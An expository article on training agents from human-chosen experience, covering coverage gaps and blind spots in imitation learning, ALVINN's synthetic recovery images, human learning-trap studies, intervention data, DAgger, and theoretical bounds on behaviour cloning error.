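# Agents trained on human-chosen experience: coverage, blind spots and safe exploration

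## How people come to choose what an agent experiences

An artificial agent is a program that takes in a situation and picks an action, which affects the situation it faces next. Many agents learn to do this from experience, and people usually decide what much of that experience will be. For example, developers can train a program to steer a car by recording hours of competent driving and having the program copy it. Competent drivers keep to their lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car sliding off the road. The program may steer well while the car stays where the drivers stayed, but once the car slides toward the verge, the program has almost no evidence about what to do. The developers left this gap unintentionally.

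### Basic terms

A *state* is the situation an agent is in when it chooses an action. For the car, this is its position, heading and speed, and whatever the camera picks up. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, and *behaviour cloning* means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the data as pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is a state and uᵢ is what the expert did there. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the sum of L(π(xᵢ), uᵢ), where L measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. The sum includes only states in the recordings, so training does not penalise a policy for what it would do in any other state, even if that would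 be disastrous.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, a reward function scores the results, and training reinforces behavior that scores highly. The agent's own actions help determine which states it visits, which is called *self-directed exploration*. When people determine the states, the exploration is *guided*. A lot of real training mixes the two.

*Coverage* is how well the training data represent the states and actions that a policy will encounter or need. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the agent encounters in use. Behaviour cloning tends to cause this shift because the agent's own small errors compound and take it away from anything the expert did.

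A *blind spot* is a region of states where the agent makes mistakes without any sign that it is likely to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on research problems related to accidents in machine learning, gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which perform very badly on noisy speech but still report high confidence. It also describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. This gap in its training would be much less dangerous if the robot stopped and signalled for help when it saw a cat.

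### Four channels of human choice

People choose an agent's states by demonstrating the task, intervening while the agent acts, setting its tasks and starting points, and writing the reward or grading scheme.

An agent trained on demonstrations sees only the states the demonstrator visits. Skilled demonstrators can leave larger gaps, since experts avoid more trouble than novices do. Whether these gaps do harm depends on whether the agent will ever end up in the missing states. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated games. Demonstrations sometimes failed to cover important errors that the agent would make. In other cases they were enough to keep the agent out of the dangerous regions altogether, so the lack of data from those regions did no harm.

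In an *intervention*, a person lets the agent act and takes control when something goes wrong. The states come partly from the agent's own policy, so they include mistakes that a demonstrator would never make. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found such corrections informative because they respond directly to what the agent did, whereas a demonstration shows only that the expert would have acted differently, and two different actions can both be fine. But the supervisor still decides when to step in, and one who does so at the first sign of trouble prevents the agent from experiencing what might have followed. Gammelli and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent also requests a demonstration when its estimated confidence falls below a threshold. This helps with gaps the agent can detect, but in a blind spot its confidence stays high and it doesn't make a request.

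People also choose an agent's tasks and starting points, though these choices are easier to overlook. In a driving simulator, for example, someone decides which roads to include, where the car starts each episode, and what ends the episode. If every episode ends as soon as a wheel leaves the road, the agent gets no experience of steering back onto it.

The reward steers the agent more indirectly, because training strengthens the actions that score well and those actions then determine where the agent goes next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that it is often impractical for designers to score what they care about. For a cleaning robot, the real standard might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designers use something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible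 on the floor. A robot with that reward never gets a lower score for the mess under a rug, however often it visits the rug.

This bears on what it means to train an agent with "no human data". The phrase normally means that the agent had no demonstrations to copy. Gammelli and colleagues write the probability of a whole run of states and actions under a policy π as

p₀(x₀) × ∏ π(uₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ),

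where p₀ is the distribution of starting states, the second p describes how the world responds to actions, and the product runs over time steps. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected sum of γᵗR(xₜ, uₜ) over such runs, with R the reward function and γ a factor that sets how much later rewards count. Learning changes π. People ordinarily supply p₀, R and γ, and in a simulator they supply the world's responses as well. So an agent can learn without a single human example and still depend heavily on human choices about where it starts and what counts as success.

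### Why people guide agents at all

Despite these gaps, developers don't simply let agents explore everything, partly because undirected exploration can be far too slow. Suppose a task gives a reward only after twenty correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. An agent that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Practical algorithms do better, but Gammelli and colleagues still list the large number of interactions needed, and rewards that arrive rarely or late, among the main limitations of learning by trial and error without a model of the world. For physical robots, each attempt also takes time, equipment, energy and human effort to supervise and reset the machine, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. A failed attempt may also break something, or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot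 continue.

People also choose what an agent experiences because exploration can be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that common exploration methods either pick some actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid catastrophe. In a video game this only lowers the score, but a robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground. Engineers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre for such cases, but this works only when few things can go wrong and they know all of them beforehand.

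The paper therefore suggests using demonstrations. If an algorithm can learn from expert examples of near-optimal behaviour, it may need little or no exploration. If it needs to learn more, the demonstrations can supply a baseline policy, and the designers can limit how far the agent strays from it. Other options include exploring in simulation, exploring only where every mistake is recoverable, and having a person check risky actions. Human checks are impractical when an agent explores too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

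I think the proposal is sensible, but it has a drawback that follows from the paper's own premises. According to the same passage, an agent must explore to find the states that near-optimal performance requires. Keeping the agent close to its demonstrations makes it safer during training, but also makes it unlikely to discover what lies beyond them.

### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early neural network that steered a real vehicle, shows how these choices affect an agent. It drove the Navlab, a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, which learned from simulated road images and had no human driver to copy. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that 1,200 synthetic scenes were enough for the van to follow a 400-metre path through a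 wooded part of the campus at 3.5 miles per hour. But when the synthetic roads curved less than the test road, the network had trouble with a sharp bend.

Pomerleau then switched to real driving. A person drove for about five minutes while the network learned to match the current camera image to the person's steering direction. Because the person drove well and kept the van in the middle of the road, the network never saw how to recover from being off-centre, and it sometimes strayed when it drove by itself. It could also lose what it had learned about curves if a training run ended on a long straight stretch.

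Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* why the project rejected the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to turn learning off while the van veered away and back on while it returned, or the network would have learned to veer too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, which is slow, and dangerous in traffic.

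So the software made up the missing views. It shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 0.6 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off its heading. Each new image needed a correct steering direction, and no human had supplied one. The software calculated it from a simple model: steer along the arc that brings the van back to the point the person was heading for. The radius of that arc is

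r = (l² + d²) / 2d,

where l is the distance the van covers in two or three seconds, and d is how far to the side of the target it would end up by driving straight on. The recovery lessons thus came from the designer's geometry. A buffer of 200 recent and older examples, balanced between left and right turns, dealt with the forgetting.

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path, after training them on a separate stretch that ended in a long right turn. The network trained only on raw camera images soon drove off the right side. The network trained with shifted images but no buffer kept the van on the path, on average 28.9 centimetres right of centre. Adding the buffer reduced the average offset to 2.7 centimetres. All three networks had processed the same number of images, so the improvement came from the choice of images.

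Synthetic coverage can also introduce errors, though. Shifting an image leaves a strip at the edge that the camera did not capture, and the first method for filling it smeared the road markings sideways. The length of the smear happened to predict the right steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and performed poorly on real images, which had no smears. A more realistic filling method cut steering error by 37% on 100 test images.

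Shifted images also could not supply events the camera had never recorded. A typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and Pomerleau (1992) reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a passing car could later make the steering erratic. He again modeled the rare scenes and added them to the data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles by itself.

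### Who owns a blind spot

A blind spot can come from the guide, who never visited the situation; from the designer, who never set it up or never scored it; or from the agent, whose own search missed it. The source is whichever of them could have removed the gap by choosing differently, and the right repair depends on which one it is. If a robotaxi fails because of how its driving was scored, more footage of good driving will not help.

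Sometimes the test points away from the obvious suspect. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction. In the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because it had relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. More skilful driving would have changed nothing here. A training run in the opposite direction probably would have, so the gap belongs to whoever planned the route. (On a small project the driver and the planner may be the same person, which is a reason to ask about choices and leave job titles out of it.)

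Ramakrishnan and colleagues give a clearer example of a designer's gap by imagining a driving simulator without ambulances or fire trucks. An agent trained there will confidently keep driving near an ambulance when it should pull over. Their definition of a blind spot is narrower than the one above and covers this mismatch. A simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the agent. If the agent has no feature that separates "ambulance" from "no ambulance", no amount of practice in the simulator will teach it to treat them differently. The definition also makes safety hard to establish from feedback. A single unacceptable action is enough to prove that a blind spot exists, but even a long run of acceptable ones proves little, because the same action may be unacceptable in the next real state that looks the same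 to the agent.

An agent's own actions can leave a gap in its experience. Suppose a maze has a small reward near the entrance and a large one down a side corridor. The designers built the corridor and scored it properly, and no guide steered the agent away from it. But the agent found the small reward early, training strengthened that route, and the agent never tried the corridor. Different actions during training would have closed the gap.

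The test can attribute a gap to more than one party. ALVINN's guide, the human driver, could have swerved, or the designer could have synthesised the off-centre views, and either change would have been enough. The gap started with the guide's driving, but the designer had the easier and safer repair. The test can also seem to attribute every gap to the designers, since they wrote the learning algorithm, including how often it tries something new. To attribute any gaps to the agent, one has to hold the algorithm, tasks, starting points and reward fixed, and ask whether other actions open to the agent would have exposed the problem. If so, the gap is the agent's. If the designers had forbidden those actions, for example by tying exploration closely to a demonstrated baseline, the gap is theirs, and perhaps also that of the guide whose habits set the baseline.

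## Studies of human guides: which situations they leave out

ALVINN's human drivers kept the van off the verge because they drove well. People also avoid situations with less justification, because one attempt went badly and they never tried again. Recordings of their behaviour look the same in both cases, since the avoided situations don't appear in them.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and after that won't sit on a cold one either. A learner who repeats what worked and drops what failed becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is against risky options, whose results vary enough for a first try to mislead, and against new ones.

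Suppose 100 people each try an unfamiliar technique once, and it is a good one that works seven times in ten. Thirty of them fail, conclude that it doesn't work, and never try it again. A developer later records all 100 doing the task. The recordings of those thirty show competent people using other methods, with no trace of their earlier failures. An agent trained on these recordings can't tell whether they avoid the technique because it is bad or because they were unlucky once.

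The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the technique works only three times in ten, thirty people will have good luck at first, but they will try it again and soon find that it usually fails. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to people who still choose an option they think inferior, but less often, because they too collect less of the evidence that could change their minds.

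Denrell and March found that learners try risky and new things more often when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember past results less reliably. But such learners are also more likely to persist with bad options. People who learn quickly from failure make good demonstrators in one sense, and they are also the people we should expect to avoid risky and new options most often.

### Learning traps in adults and children

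A single unlucky try can also put people off a whole category. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied *learning traps*, false beliefs that persist even with extensive experience. Their participants chose whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. Most bees were friendly and earned points when approached, but those with a particular combination of two features were dangerous and took points away. Anyone who avoided a bee did not find out whether it was dangerous.

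If the dangerous bees have two legs and single wings, someone who loses points to one may decide to avoid all two-legged bees. This prevents further losses, but they also avoid the friendly two-legged bees with double wings, the only ones that could prove the rule wrong. Only about a fifth of participants learned the correct rule. Rich and Gureckis tried several remedies, including unique markings on each bee and some randomness in the outcomes, but people still made this mistake.

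Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, turned the task into a game that young children could play. The game had 16 blocks, each with spots or stripes, in black or white. Three of the four combinations were "zaffs", which made a machine light up with a happy face and earned the player a star or sticker. The fourth made a sad face appear and lost the player two. Players saw the blocks one at a time and decided whether to put each on the machine.

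Of 42 adults, 10% found the correct rule. Another 69% used a simpler, incorrect rule based on pattern alone or colour alone, such as "striped blocks are bad". They tried only 59% of the zaffs they saw, and this share did not rise as the game went on. In a second study, 70% of 64 children aged four to seven found the correct rule. This figure overstates the children's success because the researchers had excluded 31 others whose answers contradicted what they had seen.

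A third study applied the same exclusion rules to 64 children and 45 adults, and children were still more likely to learn the correct rule. The researchers also asked players to guess what each of the first four blocks would do, and found no evidence that children and adults guessed differently. But according to a statistical model of the choices, adults tried a block they expected to be bad about 6% of the time, compared with 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and 76% for four- and five-year-olds. The youngest children scored lower as a result, finishing with 8.75 stickers on average against the adults' 11.16 stars. A developer who selected demonstrators by score would therefore have picked the adults, who were less likely to have learned the correct rule.

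The fourth study comes closest to the situation of an agent that learns from someone else's choices. Players could no longer choose which blocks to test. Some saw all four combinations on the machine, as a typical child would have. Others saw only three, as a typical adult would have. The results followed the evidence:

| Players | Correct rule after seeing all four combinations | Correct rule after seeing three |
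|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–5 | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

The correct rule and the wrong one both fitted the three combinations the players had seen, yet 62% of the children who saw them chose a one-feature rule. The person choosing the evidence had left out the cases that would have distinguished the two rules, and these children guessed a rule that was simple and plausible but wrong.

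These experiments are short games with small stakes, and adults with years of practice at a real task might do better than the adults did with 16 blocks. The children's advantage was also limited, because they often failed to apply the rule to blocks of a new colour.

### Moves that professional Go players had neglected

The board game Go can be used to test whether experience and competition are enough to remove gaps among real experts. Professionals have played it for high stakes for generations and studied one another's games closely. If that were enough, few gaps should have remained by 2016, when programs began to beat the best human players.

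In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They also checked whether each move was novel, meaning absent from earlier records. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals' moves improved markedly, and novel moves became more common and more strongly associated with good play.

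This suggests that the whole community had been overlooking good options. A program that only copied professional games from before 2016 would have overlooked them too, however many players it copied. The study can't show why players had neglected these moves. Some may have looked bad after a few early losses, as in the hot stove effect, and teachers may have discouraged others. The study is also a before-and-after comparison that uses a program to judge the moves, so it would miss any good move that both the players and the program undervalue.

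### What demonstrations miss and corrections catch

Correcting the agent while it acts can reach some of the situations that demonstrations leave out. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a simulated supervisor in place of a human when they compared the two. In symbols, their definition of a blind spot sets B(s) = 1 for a simulator state s if

there is a real state r that looks like s to the agent, with A(r, π(s)) = 1.

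Here π(s) is the action the agent learned to take in s, and A equals 1 if that action is unacceptable in r and 0 otherwise. The agent had to learn from a limited number of labels to predict which states were blind spots, and could later use those predictions to decide when to ask for help.

One of the test games was a version of Catcher, in which the agent moves a paddle beneath falling fruit. All fruit was good in training, but in the "real" game some was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly under it. The agent could not see which kind was falling. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried five kinds of feedback. The table gives the F1 score for states that had not appeared in the feedback. This score combines how many blind spots the agent found with how many of its alarms were right, and 1 is perfect. The strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while the lenient one objected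 only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Where the states came from | What the label told the agent | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | Random selection | Whether its action was acceptable | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random, compared | Random selection | Whether its action matched the supervisor's | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstration, reviewed | The supervisor's own play | Whether its action was acceptable | 0.453 | 0.152 |
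| Demonstration, compared | The supervisor's own play | Whether its action matched the supervisor's | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | The agent's play, with interruptions | Whether its action was acceptable | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random selection did best, but a real person could hardly give feedback that way, since they would have to jump between unrelated moments of a task. Among the more realistic options, corrections beat demonstrations only when the supervisor was lenient. A good player moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain few states close to it. A lenient supervisor lets the agent drift toward the fruit before stepping in, and so collects labels there. A strict supervisor interrupts at the first deviation, so the agent stays on nearly the same path as a demonstration and misses nearly the same states.

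Adding accurate information to demonstrations sometimes made the agent perform worse. In the "reviewed" condition, the agent asked about every state where it would have acted differently from the demonstrator. The lenient supervisor truthfully answered that moving toward a bad fruit was acceptable while the fruit was still far away. The agent marked those states as safe, moved in, and reached states that no demonstration had covered. The same thing happened in a version of Flappy Bird. With a lenient supervisor, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one using reviewed demonstrations scored −373. Corrections raised the score to −125, with the agent asking for help 14% of the time, but an agent that always asked scored 13.

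Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their supervisor by training a second agent on the real game. This agent learned the value of every action and flagged the first agent's choice whenever its value fell too far below that of the best action. The setup doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

### How real people intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps across all participants. They watched two camera views and could take over with a hand-held controller. The researchers separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used it to estimate V(s), the value of state s, which is higher when success is closer.

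If people reacted to bad actions, the robot's actions just before a takeover should have been worse than its actions at other times. They were almost the same. What differed was recent progress, which the researchers measured as

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ),

the change in value over the last k steps. People tended to take over after this had levelled off or fallen. A model based on stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers in data that the researchers had held back, against 45% for a model based on bad actions. Neither was precise, though: only 17.5% of the progress model's alarms coincided with a real takeover. The participants' task was also to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, which may account for part of the pattern.

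This affects how an agent should interpret a supervisor's silence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated the agent's action as acceptable whenever no one interrupted it. But a real supervisor may stay silent only because the robot still seems to be making progress. A robot that scrapes the table while moving briskly toward its goal might receive no correction, and a learner that took silence for approval would record the scraping as safe. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test such a case, but their results make it a reasonable worry.

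The corrections were unreliable. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The researchers divided the number of steps needed to finish after a given action by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had been when the person stepped in.

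Some of this gap probably reflects where people intervene. A person who takes over from a stuck robot starts from an awkward position that a demonstrator would rarely get into, so the two ratios come from different states. The estimates also depend on a trained policy that may do the task differently, such as by grasping an object from the left when the person would use the right. Even so, an intervention can bring a neglected state into the training data without showing the agent what to do there. The researchers therefore treated corrections as hints about where to explore, which raised success rates by 10 to 50% over other methods.

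### Whether more guides remove gaps or share them

Recruiting more people is an obvious remedy for one person's omissions. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from six people who controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones. The researchers classed two of the six as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". Each person gave 50 demonstrations for most tasks. The study is known as robomimic, after the software and datasets that came with it.

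The better pair of operators took 185 time steps on average to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, while the worse pair took 357. Ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time after training on 100 demonstrations from the better pair, and 22.0% after training on 100 from the worse pair. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered success from 58.7% to 46.7%. But when Mandlekar and colleagues used a network with a memory of recent steps, the same addition raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%.

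Using more operators did not make up for lower skill, either. On the same task, the memory network succeeded 78.0% of the time when trained on 300 demonstrations from all six operators, and 84.0% when trained on 200 from one experienced operator. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, both datasets led to 100% success.

Mandlekar and colleagues measured success from the same range of starting positions that the demonstrators had used, so a policy that had learned to recover from rare accidents would score little higher for it. Their result therefore does not show that the extra guides failed to fill gaps. Slow, clumsy demonstrations may well contain more of the missed grasps and recoveries that an expert's recordings lack.

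*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, gives more direct evidence from people caught in learning traps. Adults played a version of the bee game, then saw which bees a virtual player had approached, but not the results. Among people using a wrong one-feature rule, 93.3% of those who watched the player use the same rule were still using it at the end, while nearly 40% of those who watched the player use the correct rule worked it out. In a second experiment, the player used a different wrong rule, and about 30% of people still found the correct one.

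The block game shows how one mistaken person can help another. Suppose only white striped blocks are bad. A player who avoids white blocks will try both kinds of black block, while a player who avoids striped blocks will try both kinds of spotted block. Neither knows the rule, but between them they try every good combination. If every player avoids white blocks, no one will try a white spotted one, however many players there are.

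Hayes and colleagues' participants could go back to the game and test what they had seen. An agent that only copies demonstrations can't, so when one guide approached black striped blocks and the other avoided them, it would have no results to show which was right. Hayes and colleagues also suspect that watching someone with a wrong rule before starting to learn could discourage exploration, especially if that person seems to be an expert. They did not test this, but developers use the same order when they train an agent on demonstrations first.

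The value of extra guides therefore depends on why each one avoids something. In the example of the 100 people, 30 had independently given up on a good technique after bad luck. If a developer picks three of the 100 at random, the chance that all three avoid it is about 2.5%. If one teacher had tried the technique, had bad luck and warned all 100 students off it, the chance would be 100%, and hiring more of those students would not lower it. Professional Go players learned from the same games, so they were probably closer to the second case.

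## Theory of coverage: what can be learned from states someone else chose

However many guides a developer recruits, their recordings will leave out some states. How much this hurts the agent's performance depends on whether its own mistakes take it into those states and how badly it does there. Theorists have worked out limits on this loss. Most are worst-case results, meaning that the loss gets that large on some problem that fits the assumptions but is smaller on many real problems.

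### Why one slip can cost a whole run

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. For a car, the penalty might be 1 whenever it is off the road. Behaviour cloning produces a *clone*, a policy that copies the expert but picks a different action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If each mistake added a penalty of 1 at that step and none later, the clone's total penalty would exceed the expert's by about Tε.

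Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that it can do worse by as much as T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this bound and look for a way around it. The bound follows from a simple count:

1. Up to its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert might visit. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate in the states the expert visits at step t.
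2. That mistake may take the clone somewhere the expert never went. It has no training data there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at step t and at every later step. This comes to T at most.
3. Adding up over all steps gives at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The average of these rates is ε, so their sum is Tε, and the total is T × Tε = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone would lose 0.1 steps per run on average if each mistake lost only one step, but the bound is 10. The average loss reaches 10 if all the mistakes fall on the first step, because the clone then has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps. If the same number of mistakes is spread evenly across the run, the average loss is about 5, still fifty times the loss from one-step mistakes.

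More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and Bagnell's group trained a simple steering program to copy a human player of the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in.

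### Labels on the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the basic version, the policy keeps driving, even when it drives badly, while the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions. The expert does not have to take control, as they would in an intervention.

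Now let ε be the error rate in the states the policy itself visits. In one run, the policy acts for t steps and the expert finishes the task. In another, the expert takes over one step earlier. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, so if the policy's action matches the expert's, their losses are equal. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss when the expert does everything afterwards. On average, the first run's loss is then higher by at most u times the policy's error rate at step t. Replacing the expert with the policy one step at a time, until the policy performs all T steps, therefore adds at most uTε.

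If the expert can always recover with a loss of 2, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.2. But if a mistake is irreversible, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. A robot that drops a glass on its first move has failed the whole task, even if the expert takes over. Labels given afterwards can't undo the mistake, so in theories of irreversible mistakes, the agent asks a mentor before it acts.

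Falls were less serious in the racing game because the software put the kart back in the middle of the track. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. An older method, which mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's policy learned to get unstuck because its training data now included stuck positions from its own runs. It did slightly better when the expert shared control in the early rounds, possibly because an early policy acting alone fills the data with near-identical views of Mario stuck in one place.

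DAgger's ε may also be higher than the clone's, because one policy has to fit both the expert's states and the states its own mistakes lead to. The guarantee is useful only if some policy in the chosen class can do well on all of these states.

### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which cloning does not do badly on long tasks, although researchers have often taken the T²ε bound to mean that it must.

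Their analysis counts runs instead of steps. Suppose again that T = 100 and the clone is wrong at one step in 1,000. If the mistakes are scattered, as many as one run in ten may contain one, and losing all the reward from those runs gives an average loss of 100 × 0.1 = 10 per run. If the mistakes are bunched together, perhaps only one run in 1,000 contains any, and the average loss is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound therefore depends on ρ, the share of runs with at least one mistake. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the clone falls short of the expert by at most Rρ on average. ρ is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the clone's, because the two are identical until the first mistake.

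A common training method keeps ρ small. The *log loss* adds log(1/π(a | x)) for each action a that the expert took in state x, so a policy pays heavily for giving a low probability to anything the expert did. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the designers have a finite set of |Π| candidate policies and n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall is then at most

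8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound on the shortfall does not depend on the run length T when R is fixed. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to 1 per step, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The conditions are demanding, though. The candidates must include the expert's own policy, or the resulting error may again grow with the length of the task. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as neural networks normally do, so that each step provides evidence about the others. The T² factor returns if every step has a separate policy, and it can also return if the expert acts partly at random.

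Foster and colleagues tested the theory with experts they had trained by reinforcement learning, so they could give each clone the same architecture as its expert. Longer runs did not widen the gap between clone and expert in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did widen it in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert.

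Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can beat log-loss cloning for every set of candidate policies, but deliberate exploration can help greatly on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a state where the expert's choice would reveal which of two policies it follows. The expert never goes there, and DAgger doesn't look for the state because it only visits places that its imitation of the expert leads to. An agent that goes there on purpose and asks the expert what to do can identify the right policy almost at once. The example is contrived, as Foster and colleagues admit, but neither the expert's demonstrations nor its corrections would provide this information.

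### When actions are continuous

Counting mistakes makes sense when an action is a button press or a word. With a steering angle, the clone may choose 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3.00, so it almost never matches exactly and ρ is close to 100%. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that more data can steadily shrink a clone's average error while the share of exact matches stays at zero. How much worse the clone performs than the expert then depends on whether small errors fade or grow.

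A simplified version of their argument uses a machine whose distance from its target is x. At each step, the new distance is either 1.1x or −1.1x, plus whatever correction the agent applies. The expert knows which sign is right and reaches the target exactly on its first move. Its recordings therefore show the machine at 0 and contain no evidence about the sign. The clone misses the target slightly. If it then applies a correction of −1.1x, the error disappears when the sign is plus but more than doubles at every step when the sign is minus. With no correction, the error grows by 10% per step either way. No correction that is a fixed multiple of x shrinks the error for both signs.

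The full theorem is more surprising because it covers *stable* machines, where disturbances die away if nobody reacts to them. On some such problems, a smooth clone with no randomness, or with the same randomness in every state, has an error in use at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. For machines that are unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, or about 1,000 after ten steps, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid this.

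Simchowitz and colleagues built the stable example in simulation. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the machine rose. Random commands, or none at all, did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the machine settled by itself.

The results are compatible because they start from different assumptions:

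| Case | Main assumptions | Extra cost, or error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Error rate ε in the expert's states | Up to T²ε |
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | Error rate ε in the policy's own states; one mistake adds at most u | Up to about uTε |
| Log-loss cloning, by Foster and colleagues | Consistent expert among the candidates; shared parameters | At most of order R/n |
| Continuous actions, stable machine, by Simchowitz and colleagues | Unknown dynamics; smooth, simple clone | On some problems, at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the training error, up to a ceiling |
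| Continuous actions, unstable machine, by Simchowitz and colleagues | Unknown dynamics; any clone | On some problems, at least of order 2ᵀ times the training error, up to a ceiling |

Log-loss cloning escapes the horizon penalty by matching the expert exactly on most runs. This is feasible when actions are discrete, such as words or button presses, but not when they are continuous, such as steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the surrounding states.

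### Chunks of actions and deliberate noise

Roboticists were already using action chunking and exploratory data collection. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why each helps and when it fails.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state, chooses several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. On a stable machine, an early error fades while the chunk runs because the policy isn't reacting to it. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's error in use is at most a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine's stability.

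The researchers tested this on a difficult tool-hanging task in robomimic, the simulated robot arms that Mandlekar and colleagues used. A trained policy served as the expert and supplied 100 runs. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting many actions but executing only the first helped far less. The arm's built-in controller provides stability by keeping the arm close to the position the policy commands. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has no such controller.

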